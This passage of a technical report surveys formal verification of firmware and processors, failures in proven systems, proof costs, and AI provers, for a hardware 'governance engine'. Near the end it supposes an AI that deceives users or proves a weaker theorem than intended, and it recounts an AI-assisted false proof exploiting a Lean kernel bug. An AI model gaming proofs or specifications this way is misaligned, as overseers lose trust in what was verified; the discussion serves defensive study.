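The conversion seems to have been manageable. In late 2018 a small NVIDIA team took three months to move nearly all the code of two applications from C to SPARK. By mid-2022 the number of trained developers had grown from five to more than fifty. James Xu, a manager at NVIDIA, had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay "a minor annoyance" on small, well-isolated components. AdaCore has an obvious interest in telling this story, but Buschardt's account is specific enough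 to be credible. He calls his first attempts at proving non-trivial algorithms disastrous, and says he later found the compiled code almost identical to what the C version produced.

### Automatic tools on Intel's TDX module

Intel has tried to verify existing C firmware instead of rewriting it. Its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a customer's virtual machine from the company that operates the server. The TDX module, firmware that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, enforces this protection. Like a governance engine, it has to accept requests from the server's operator while treating that operator as a possible attacker.

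Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, selected 22 of the module's 108 interface functions and generated 418 verification tasks from the production code. One function, for example, configures an encryption key and requires certain bits of an address to be zero. A typical task gives every relevant input and piece of memory an unknown value, assumes the request violates such a requirement, calls the function, and checks that it returns the specified error code. Other tasks check that a function leaves certain registers unchanged, or that it can finish with a particular status code.

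The tools had no model of Intel's special instructions, so the team replaced each one with a stand-in that could return any value, and refined it only if it caused a false alarm. This is sound because a property that holds for every possible result also holds for the real one. Most of the stand-ins needed no refinement.

The team ran six leading tools, with up to an hour of processor time per task. Together, the tools solved 245 tasks, or 59%. KLEE, which executes programs on unknown values, solved 237, and the model checker CBMC solved 117. Three others, CPAchecker, Mopsa and UAutomizer, solved none. The 59% includes tasks that a tool solves by finding one run that reaches a given point, and it covers only a fifth of the interface functions, so it is not the share of the firmware that the team proved correct.

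Many failures occurred before the analysis began. Firmware often stores data in a hardware register as one type and reads it as another, for example as a single number and then as several short fields. In C, programmers express this with nested unions, which UAutomizer could not process in any of the tasks. Several tools also mishandled instructions specifying the exact layout of data in memory. Firmware for a governance engine would be new, so its developers could avoid most of these patterns or choose a language like SPARK.

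Results also varied by function. The tools solved 19 of 21 tasks for a function that checks that virtual processors' data has been fully flushed, but only 5 of 25 for one that reclaims memory pages. Loops over a large table of memory pages were particularly difficult. In another case, removing code irrelevant to the property reduced the time for a task from over an hour to seconds.

The study took 10 to 12 person-months and left out some of the most important security properties. It did not cover whether one customer's data can leak to another's machine, or what happens when several requests run at once. No available tool could check the integrity of the module's complex data structures. Manual reviews are still necessary. Google notes in its own report on TDX that a review by Microsoft and Intel found several vulnerabilities in the module.

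Checking functions one at a time also misses errors in how they work together. To set up a protected machine, the operator has to create it, configure its key, add memory and initialise it, in that order. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) reports on later work with Princeton University that verified eight such sequences, involving 25 functions. The team first proved a short summary of what each function requires and guarantees, then used the summaries in place of the code. Without the summaries, verifying each sequence exceeded a two-hour limit. The same method would suit a governance engine, where an update, a count, a decision and a release have to follow one another correctly.

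### Matching a processor to its instruction set

Proofs about firmware usually assume that the processor executes each instruction as documented. Engineers check this by comparing the definition of the instruction set with the processor's RTL, the description of its logic from which the chip is made. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check for a small open-source core that Microsoft designed for embedded devices.

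CHERIoT-Ibex adds a form of memory protection called CHERI to Ibex, an ordinary RISC-V core. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the limits of the memory it may access, and a list of permitted operations. The processor checks every memory access in hardware, whereas seL4's kernel enforces its capabilities in software. Programs can derive new capabilities only from existing ones, and the new ones can never grant more access than the originals. If a parser for policy files tried to read past its buffer, the processor would stop it.

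The instruction set is formally defined in a language called Sail. The team automatically translated this definition into a hardware description so that a model checker, a tool that reasons about every state a circuit can reach, could compare it with the core. They proved that if both start in the same state, the core sends the same sequence of reads and writes to memory as the definition prescribes, however long it runs.

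In slightly simplified notation from *Design and Large Scale Formal Verification of Modern Embedded Microprocessors*, `s(n)` is the state of the circuit at the start of step n, and `i(n)` is the instruction with any data it reads. The function `abs` extracts the parts of the state that a program can observe, such as register values. The model checker establishes two statements for every step:

```
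abs(s(n+1))                  =  Spec(abs(s(n)), i(n))
memory requests in step n    =  SpecOut(abs(s(n)), i(n))
```

The first means that each instruction changes the registers as the definition requires, and the second means that it sends the right requests to memory. By induction, the core and the definition then agree at every later step. The same kind of argument connects CompCert's source and target programs, but here the target is a circuit.

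The main complication is that the definition executes one instruction at a time, while the core works on several at once. When an instruction finishes its main stage, the verification setup evaluates the definition and stores the required result, which moves through the circuit alongside the instruction. Whenever the core writes part of its own result, the setup compares it with the stored one. Further proofs confirm that nothing changes the registers between instructions.

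The model checker uses k-induction to cover runs of any length, showing that if a property has held for k clock cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. The proof can fail because of a state that the circuit could never reach, so the team had to find invariants that exclude such states, mostly by studying failed proofs. For example, the core saves space by encoding a capability's limits relative to its address, and it stores some partial results to speed up decoding. One invariant states that these partial results are always correct.

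The work uncovered about 30 bugs, four of which broke the rule that a derived capability can't grant more access than its source. In one, the core flagged an illegal load instruction but still sent the request to memory. If the reply arrived late, just as another instruction was finishing, the circuit merged the two addresses bit by bit and stored the result. Because a capability's limits depend on its address, it could then cover a different region of memory. An ordinary test would find this only if it combined the illegal instruction with the right delay. Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that the design was still immature and that intensive simulation would have found some of the other bugs.

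The theorem has several conditions:

- The team proved it against their own modified version of the Sail definition, which they believe complies with the RISC-V standard.
- Memory has to answer within ten clock cycles.
- The agreement of the two starting states was still an assumption in 2025.
- Capabilities loaded from memory have to be well formed. A faulty device with direct access to memory could violate this, which is the same danger that seL4 faces on an accelerator.

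The proof of the original Ibex core is easier for outsiders to check. In *Open source correctness proof for Ibex*, lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains Ibex, describes reproducing it with free tools, which prove about 900 properties in under 45 minutes. Rival governments could therefore rerun the proof without buying commercial software. OpenTitan, which has been suggested as a foundation for flexHEG, uses an Ibex core, although its makers would have to confirm that their configuration matches the one in the proof. The effort was also modest. According to his website, Ploix proved the individual instructions of CHERIoT-Ibex correct in the summer of 2023 and extended the result to whole sequences the following summer. Ploix (2026) applies the approach to another CHERI core.

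The theorem constrains the order and content of memory requests but not their timing. Mueller (2025) points out that verification against a definition that leaves out timing misses timing leaks, and aims instead to prove confidentiality and integrity directly on the RTL.

### From the circuit description to the chip

A proof about RTL applies to a design file. Software turns that file into a network of logic gates, engineers arrange the gates and wires on the chip's surface, and a factory makes the chip from that layout. Automatic tools can check that the gates compute the same functions as the RTL, but anyone relying on the proof also has to trust those tools or repeat the check with different ones.

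Manufacturers usually add test circuits, which may not appear in the RTL that engineers verified. These circuits often link the chip's registers into long chains so that the factory can read and set them when checking for defects. If the manufacturer left the chains accessible, an owner could overwrite the usage count without executing any instructions, even though the theorem about the instruction set would still be true of the original design.

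RTL also describes every signal as a 0 or a 1 that settles before the next tick of the clock. In a real chip, signals are voltages that take time to change, so the model leaves out voltage glitches like the one used against secure boot. A factory could also alter the layout. The parties could open some chips and compare them with the design under a microscope, but this provides physical evidence about the sampled chips and little about a chip that its owner modified later.

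### Proving compiled code on the verified circuit

Engineers can also reason about a compiled program as it runs on the processor's RTL, which avoids having to trust the compiler and a definition of the instruction set, as a proof about C code would require. Rosemeyer (2025) did this for part of CHERIoT's operating system in *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, an Oxford master's thesis.

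The main target was the unsealer, a routine that opens sealed capabilities. A program can store a sealed capability or pass it on but can't use it until code with the right authority unseals it. The unsealer must not leave that authority, or anything derived from it, in a register where its caller could find it.

Rosemeyer wrote the routine's machine instructions as conditions on signals inside the processor, so that the model checker considered only runs in which the core executed that code. The checker searched those runs for any that leaked a sensitive capability and found a previously unknown bug, in which the routine exposed the unsealed pointer while the processor handled an exception. Rosemeyer completed the verification for the unsealer, but the results for the code that switches between threads are partial and rely on simplifications.

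Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the program. That is encouraging for an evaluator, which is also a short routine with strict requirements. But the thesis proves that certain data doesn't leak, not that the unsealer always gives the right answer. The method also hasn't yet covered a whole operating system.

A team at Google wants to build a complete CHERIoT system with proofs at every level. Vijayaraghavan's *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* describes Rocq specifications for the processor pipeline and the operating system, but the processor itself and the proof about the operating system are unfinished. Writing the specification has already drawn attention to a problem in the operating system, which sometimes makes mistakes when it switches off interrupts to let certain operations run uninterrupted. The team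 also plans a verified loader and a verified updater, both of which a governance engine would need.

### Complete devices: Knox and Parfait

The closest precedents for a fully verified governance engine are hardware security modules, small devices that store secret keys and use them on request. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework for proving that such a device's behavior, down to the signals on its wires, matches its specification. A single proof rules out hardware bugs, software bugs and timing leaks.

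Suppose a device compares an entered PIN with the stored one digit by digit and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so it is functionally correct. But an attacker can measure how long each refusal takes and work out the digits one at a time.

Knox rules this out by comparing the device with an emulator. The emulator has to reproduce every signal on the device's output wires, in every clock cycle, using only the specification's outputs. In the PIN example, the emulator would have to delay its refusal by an amount that depends on the number of correct digits. The specification returns only "wrong PIN", so no emulator can do this and the proof fails. If the device always took the same time, the emulator could imitate it, and an attacker who watched the wires would learn nothing that the specification doesn't reveal.

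Knox connects the firmware and the circuit directly to the specification in one large proof. This proof becomes unmanageable for public-key cryptography, because an optimised program on a real processor differs too much from the mathematical definition of a signature for an SMT solver to relate the two. A governance engine needs public-key cryptography to check the signatures on updates and to sign usage reports.

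Parfait, the successor that Athalye describes in his doctoral thesis, divides the proof into levels. Developers prove that each level reveals no more than the one above it, and these proofs combine into one guarantee for the whole device. They can use a different method at each level and reuse existing proofs, including CompCert's.

| | Knox | Parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Largest published example | Token that generates one-time passwords | Module that signs certificates, on an Ibex core |
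| Hardware description | 2,950 lines | 13,500 lines |
| Software | 360 lines | 2,300 lines |
| Specification | 10 lines, plus the definition of the password algorithm | 40 lines |

The specifications are short enough for negotiators' technical advisers to read in an afternoon. The advisers could trust the design without reading the certificate module's 15,800 lines of hardware and software code, although they would still have to trust the proof tools and the model of the circuit. The module has nearly five times as much code as the Knox token, a large advance in two years, but is still far smaller than the firmware of a modern GPU.

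The certificate module is a good model for the part of a governance engine that signs usage reports. It receives a request and returns a signature made with a secret key. It doesn't run downloaded policies or inspect network traffic, and a proof that also covered those functions would be much harder. Athalye, Kaashoek and colleagues suggest a way to limit this difficulty in *The K2 Architecture for Trustworthy Hardware Security Modules*. K2 strictly separates input and output, storage, and computation on secrets, so that engineers can verify each part on its own. A governance engine built this way could keep its key and usage count behind a small verified interface, while a separate circuit handled the traffic.

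## What has gone wrong in software that was proven correct?

A small verified interface protects the key and the usage count only if its proof describes the real device and covers everything its users need. Researchers have tested programs that were proven correct and found failures with four causes. Sometimes the specification was wrong or left out a property. Sometimes the real hardware or network did something that the proof's model did not allow. Other failures came from ordinary bugs in unproven code next to the proven code, or from a proof-checking tool that accepted something false.

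### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. Making the copies agree is difficult because messages between servers can arrive late, twice or not at all. Governance engines that pass running totals to one another would have the same problem.

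The team read the code and specifications, exposed the servers to faulty network traffic and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven code between the protocol and the network or disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success for an incorrect program |
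| Specifications | 2 | An incorrect program could have passed verification |
| Proven protocol code | 0 | None |

IronFleet, which had the least unproven code, had no bugs of the first kind.

The count of zero depends on how one crash is classified. A Verdi server crashed when another server had missed more than 500,000 requests, because a function generated from proven Coq code ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the run-time system. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

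They also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But they explain the difference convincingly: a mistake in proven code survives only if the specification or the proof tool has a second mistake that hides it.

### A property that nobody stated

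IronFleet is meant to make several servers behave like a single one. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the servers may receive it twice. IronFleet's code recognises and ignores repeats, but its specification never required this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single request. The developers already knew that the specification didn't cover repeats and did not consider this a bug.

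In a governance engine, the same omission could let one permission release a workload twice. Inspectors could look for such gaps the way Fonseca and colleagues did, by deliberately breaking the code and checking that the proof fails. The tool they built makes these changes at random. To stop IronFleet from recognizing repeats without breaking a proof, it needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third.

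The security proof for WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, also left out a property. In WPA2, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could still decrypt some of the traffic.

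The device starts using the key after the third message and numbers its packets from the beginning. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. Many devices then reinstalled the key and restarted the numbering, and an attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message. WPA2's encryption is secure only if no packet number occurs twice with the same key. If a number repeats, an attacker can compare the two encrypted packets and learn about their contents.

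Both proven properties still held, since the attacker never learned the key. But nobody had stated that a device must install each key only once. A governance engine would have a similar fault if it reset a licence's usage count when it received the same licence again.

A specification can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a SPARK implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version but not for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions revealed it.

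Such tests help when a published standard supplies the right answers. They are less useful when designers misjudge what to trust, for example by relying on the accelerator's own report of its workload. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that engineers can then correctly prove that the system meets a specification containing that mistake. It also warns that a team under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the proof succeeds, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

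That review takes expertise. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

### What the model left out

In November 2012, the seL4 team finished its confidentiality proof and warned that the proof might miss any part of the processor's state that the kernel never reads. Within about a month, Anna Lyons found an example on the platform the team had verified.

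Arm processors have an "exclusive monitor", a piece of state that helps programs share memory. One instruction reads a memory location and sets the monitor, and another writes to the location only if the monitor is still set. The model left out the monitor because the kernel didn't use it. But the kernel also didn't clear it when switching between programs, so one program could set the monitor or leave it alone, and the next could find out which by attempting a write. Programs that the kernel was supposed to isolate could therefore have passed information to each other.

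The theorem was still true of the model. The team then looked for similar omissions by proving integrity and confidentiality properties of a much more detailed model of the Arm instruction set, which its developers had checked against real processors.

Proofs can also omit physical effects. In Rowhammer, for example, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Murray and van Oorschot point out that proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. This is another reason to give a guarantee processor its own memory, because the accelerator's owner controls how often the accelerator reads each row.

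During a security exercise on NVIDIA's SPARK firmware, Matrosov and Zabrocki (2021), in *Glitching RISC-V chips*, found an ambiguity in the RISC-V definition. It could expose chips to physical attack, and the proof did not cover it. Moy (2021), in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, sees this as a success for SPARK, because the lack of run-time errors forced the attackers to look beyond the software. Moy works for AdaCore, which develops SPARK, but his explanation is plausible. It is less reassuring for a governance engine, because the likely attacker has physical possession of the chip. Moy also acknowledges that SPARK's proof tool doesn't check timing or whether a program runs out of memory.

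### Ordinary bugs next to the proof

Verdi's clients send commands to its servers as text, with spaces and line breaks between the parts. The unproven code that prepared this text did not distinguish these separators from spaces and line breaks in a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the data of the first, and the server would execute both. Clients expected exactly one reply per request, so the extra reply also made them match later replies to the wrong requests. In one test, a client asked for the first of three stored values and received the second.

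The protocol's proof was irrelevant to this attack, because the protocol received what looked like two legitimate commands. One remedy is to send the length of each piece of data before the data itself. A policy format could use the same method so that text in a free-text field, such as a licence holder's name, can't be read as a rule.

A proven program also depends on the run-time system beneath it, which allocates memory and reads files. In 2026 AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of its theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI agent, unaware of the proofs, ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two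 bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, which had not been proven correct. The parser used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's run-time system. To store `n` bytes, the system reserved 24 + `n`. If `n` was close to 2^64, the sum wrapped around to about 23, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved memory. The ten-line evaluator had the same error, but this one was in code that the proof did not cover, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A small interpreter in C, compiled with CompCert, would not depend on Lean's run-time system.

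Two parts of a system can also each work as intended but be inconsistent with each other. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports random tests that compared a machine-checked model of a permission system with the running program. In the 188th test, the model allowed a command that the program denied. One part of the program called the permission `compute.exec`, but its list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. The mistake blocked legitimate work, but a similar mismatch in the name of a prohibition could have allowed something forbidden.

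### False proofs that the tools accepted

IronFleet's build tool once reported that every program passed verification, even one containing a false claim. The SMT solver supplied with IronFleet was crashing because its bundled libraries were incompatible. The verifier printed its error count, then a separate message that the solver had crashed. The build tool read only the first message, found no errors, and built the program.

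This bug was in the software around the verifier, and newer tools have had similar ones. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean 4.9.0 that could make the front end silently drop a theorem before it reached the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Anyone who checked only for error messages would have thought the proof had succeeded. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents built verified checkers for solvers' results, recommends also verifying the step that prints the verdict.

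A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. If it lets someone prove a contradiction, they can then prove any statement, including "this evaluator never exceeds the limit". *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls such soundness bugs rare, but several were discovered in Lean in the summer of 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them.

The best documented case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

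*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian quotes the developers' account, explains how this happened. Lean's users can define data types with parameters. When one type was nested inside another, the kernel generated an auxiliary type and checked that type instead. If the contents of the nested type didn't mention a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Lean's front end would have caught the error, but a program can send definitions directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour.

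nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one that its developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, the disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is true of accidental errors, but someone who wants a false proof accepted, such as an engineer working for one party to a chip agreement, could look for a different bug in each kernel. The other parties could recheck every proof after each bug fix. They could also write their own checkers and keep them unpublished, so that nobody could design a proof to exploit their bugs.

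Each party would have to write its checker from scratch. Another checker, lean4lean, had the July bug because its developers had adapted that part from the official kernel. Lean's *Test "cedar"* publicly compares 36 checkers on Cedar's proofs. Of these, 23 accepted the proofs, some within 15 seconds, though several of the 36 seem to be variants of one another. The other 13 did not accept the proofs, which doesn't necessarily mean they found an error.

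Some false proofs can be spotted without a second checker. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code. Extracting one byte at an enormous position in a text gave an empty text in the logic but the whole text in the compiled code. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof explicitly relied on the compiled code being correct. Lean lists the assumptions behind any theorem, and this reliance appears there as an extra axiom, so reviewers should always read that list.

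Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant that the seL4 project uses. None of the sources on these bugs reports that one let a faulty program pass as verified in real use.

### The side effects of a proof

Murray and van Oorschot raise a broader objection that applies even when the proof is sound. To make a proof succeed, engineers may change a program or restrict its use. Some of these changes also stop real attacks, but others only make the proof possible, and users lose speed or features even if the proof's assumptions don't hold on their machines. A change can also create a weakness that the proof doesn't cover. For example, the scheduler the seL4 team introduced for its confidentiality proof might open new timing channels.

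That proof also requires developers to turn off interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor when something happens. Drivers then have to check each device repeatedly for events. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users. Some of those users need only their programs' memory to be isolated. seL4 may well achieve that with interrupts on, but in 2018 no theorem had established it. If the designers of a governance engine left interrupts on so that it could respond faster to the interlock, they would lose the guarantee about the signing key.

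Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, so that they could prove the modified protocol secure with standard methods. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or only helps the proof.

The main reply is that the recorded failures in CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip were rarely in the proven code itself. Murray and van Oorschot agree that a proof lets reviewers concentrate on its assumptions instead of on thousands of lines of code. But this doesn't settle whether the restrictions are worth accepting. They should be easier to accept on a guarantee processor than on a general-purpose computer, because designers can plan the guarantee processor's hardware around the proof from the start.

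In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that comparing verified systems with unverified ones is unfair. He would give proof and other techniques the same resources and see which produces the most reliable software. Fonseca and colleagues' study can't show this, because the systems they compared differ in size, age, features and number of users.

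## What do such proofs cost, and do AI provers change the price?

Jones suggests giving proof and other techniques the same resources, which requires knowing how much work a proof takes. The seL4 team, which kept unusually detailed records, spent 2.2 person-years designing and programming the kernel, about seven months on its two formal specifications, and 11 person-years on the proof of functional correctness. They spent another nine person-years on general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

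In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser corrects the figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof that many papers quote. The 20 person-years include work on reusable tools, and people wrote 165,000 of the lines while software generated the rest. The table combines Heiser's line counts with effort figures from the seL4 team, Leroy and Torlak. CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications whose proofs rely on an SMT solver.

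| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, functional correctness | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools |
| CompCert, 2009 version | About 5,900 | – | About 32,000 | 3 person-years, including the compiler |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | – |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | – |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | – |
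| SymCert, for Cedar | 2,239 | – | 21,747 | 4 months |

seL4 cost less than $400 per line of code, or under $3.5 million in total, excluding one-off tools, according to Heiser's earlier post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost a third to a half as much. seL4 also cost less per line than estimates for software certified to a demanding security level, though those estimates vary tenfold. In 2009 the seL4 team cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, but a web page by their research group, Trustworthy Systems, gives $1,000 for the same level.

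### Why proofs grow faster than programs

Suppose a kernel has 10 operations and its proof needs 10 invariants. Engineers have to show that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes 100 small proofs. If the kernel doubles in size and both numbers rise to 20, they need 400.

Measurements of real proofs show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured a theorem's size by counting the definitions its statement depends on, and found that proof length grows roughly with the square of that number. The study covered 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and other Isabelle projects, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

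The table only partly fits this pattern. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long, which is closer to the square of 2.9 (8.4) than to 2.9. But CertiKOS's specification is shorter than SeKVM's, and its proof is four times as long.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, add that in seL4 the length of the specification grows in proportion to the length of the code, and effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these results suggest that doubling the length of a program roughly quadruples the effort of proving it. Klein and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the underlying studies measured different things. A later study of about 200 Isabelle projects found that only about 50 fitted the quadratic pattern well, though software proofs fitted best.

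Heiser therefore objects to judging a method by its lines of proof per line of code, using a sorting function as his example. It is easy to prove that the function returns a list of the right length in increasing order. But a function that ignored the numbers in its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would also pass. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input excludes that function, but still allows `[1, 0, 1]` to become `[0, 0, 1]`. The specification also has to require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer with each requirement, even though the code stays the same.

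If proof effort grows with the square of a program's size, dividing the program into ten equal, independent parts would cut the work to a tenth. Heiser calls this estimate vastly oversimplified, since someone also has to prove that the parts work together. He doubts that seL4 could benefit, because nearly everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. A governance engine's parser, evaluator and signing code need to share very little, so dividing it could save much more work.

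### What a change to proven code costs

The seL4 team also recorded what it cost to update the proof after changing the kernel:

| Change | Size or programming time | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Varies | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
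| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

A reply capability is a single-use permission to answer the process that sent a message. Before the team added it, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many existing proofs depended on those conditions. Now the kernel had to create and delete capabilities while delivering a message. Some of the conditions no longer held there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The effort needed to re-verify a change therefore depends less on its size than on how many invariants it affects.

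Proving a new property can also require changes to old proofs. Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months. Only about half of that went into proving confidentiality, while 18.5 person-months went into removing open choices from the abstract specification and repairing the functional correctness proof, and the rest went into a new scheduler.

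By 2017 seL4's proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, which the developers must update as the kernel changes. *PROMISE* (2026), a study of AI proof writing, counted about 66,900 theorems and similar statements in a recent copy of the proofs.

### What AI provers have done with systems software

AI provers are already very good at contest mathematics. Aleph's developer reports that it scored 99.4% on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university competition. There is less evidence about how well AI provers perform on software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a trial on cryptographic code at Runtime Verification, a formal methods company. Software translated the Rust code into Lean, engineers wrote specifications, and either people or AI provers wrote the proofs.

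The engineers' main example is a function of about 15 lines that returns the smallest of up to three limits. They stated six theorems about it, and Aleph proved two of them in February. In May the other four were still pending, to be proved by Aleph or a person, so two out of six is not a success rate. Across the project, AI provers reliably handled branching code and simple arithmetic. People still had to find loop invariants, prove harder algebraic identities and decide what to assume about outside code.

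Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured test on a kernel in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained a small language model, with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's existing proofs, then tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were not in the training data. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems.

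This doesn't mean that AI could have done half the work on seL4. People had already divided the problem into steps, and the model received each theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. It had also been trained on thousands of similar proofs about the same kernel, which a new project would not have. And theorems differ greatly in difficulty, so the half it proved probably accounted for less than half of the original effort. But the model is small enough to run on local hardware, and it had to write each proof in one attempt, without feedback from Isabelle. A larger model that could correct its mistakes would probably do better.

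Language models can make simple mistakes in proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows models misusing a standard proof command and citing lemmas that don't exist while attempting an seL4 theorem that experts proved in three steps. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which has been applied to proofs about how computers reach consensus, combines a language model with Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic search tool. The model writes the overall argument, Sledgehammer tries to replace the steps that fail, and any remaining errors go back to the model for correction.

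Other projects have used AI to build whole programs. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave an AI agent written descriptions of 47 RISC-V instructions and asked for a program that interprets them. A governance engine would need a similar interpreter for downloaded policies. In 30 minutes, with no human help, the agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including specifications and proofs, which a tool converted to C++. The result passed 265 tests, which the AI had also written, and ran for 12 hours on 98 million generated inputs without crashing or hanging.

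The same agent failed when it had to use Dafny, the language of AWS's authorization engine. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful explanation, so the agent kept guessing. In Rocq, the agent could see exactly what remained to be proved and work on that. This was one run with each tool, so it is only weak evidence that AI works better with proof assistants.

AI agents have also worked at much larger scale under human direction. SafeJIT's 485,000 lines of Lean prove only that a program three quarters the size of seL4 never crashes. Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a model of the borrow checker for Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker ensures that programs use references to data safely. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be four to five times as fast, but nobody has checked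 the estimate by doing the same work without AI.

### Why people still have to read the theorem

A proof assistant checks an AI's proof the same way it checks a person's. If the AI cites a lemma that doesn't exist or skips a case, the checker rejects the proof. Even if the AI makes thousands of bad attempts or tries to deceive its users, a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so nobody needs to understand how the AI found them.

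The checker can't tell whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that the faulty ten-line evaluator never allows a workload over the limit, and the AI returns a valid proof of this:

```
theorem stays_below_limit
    (h : used + ops < 2^96)
    (allowed : evaluate policy used ops now = ALLOW) :
    used + ops < policy.limit
```

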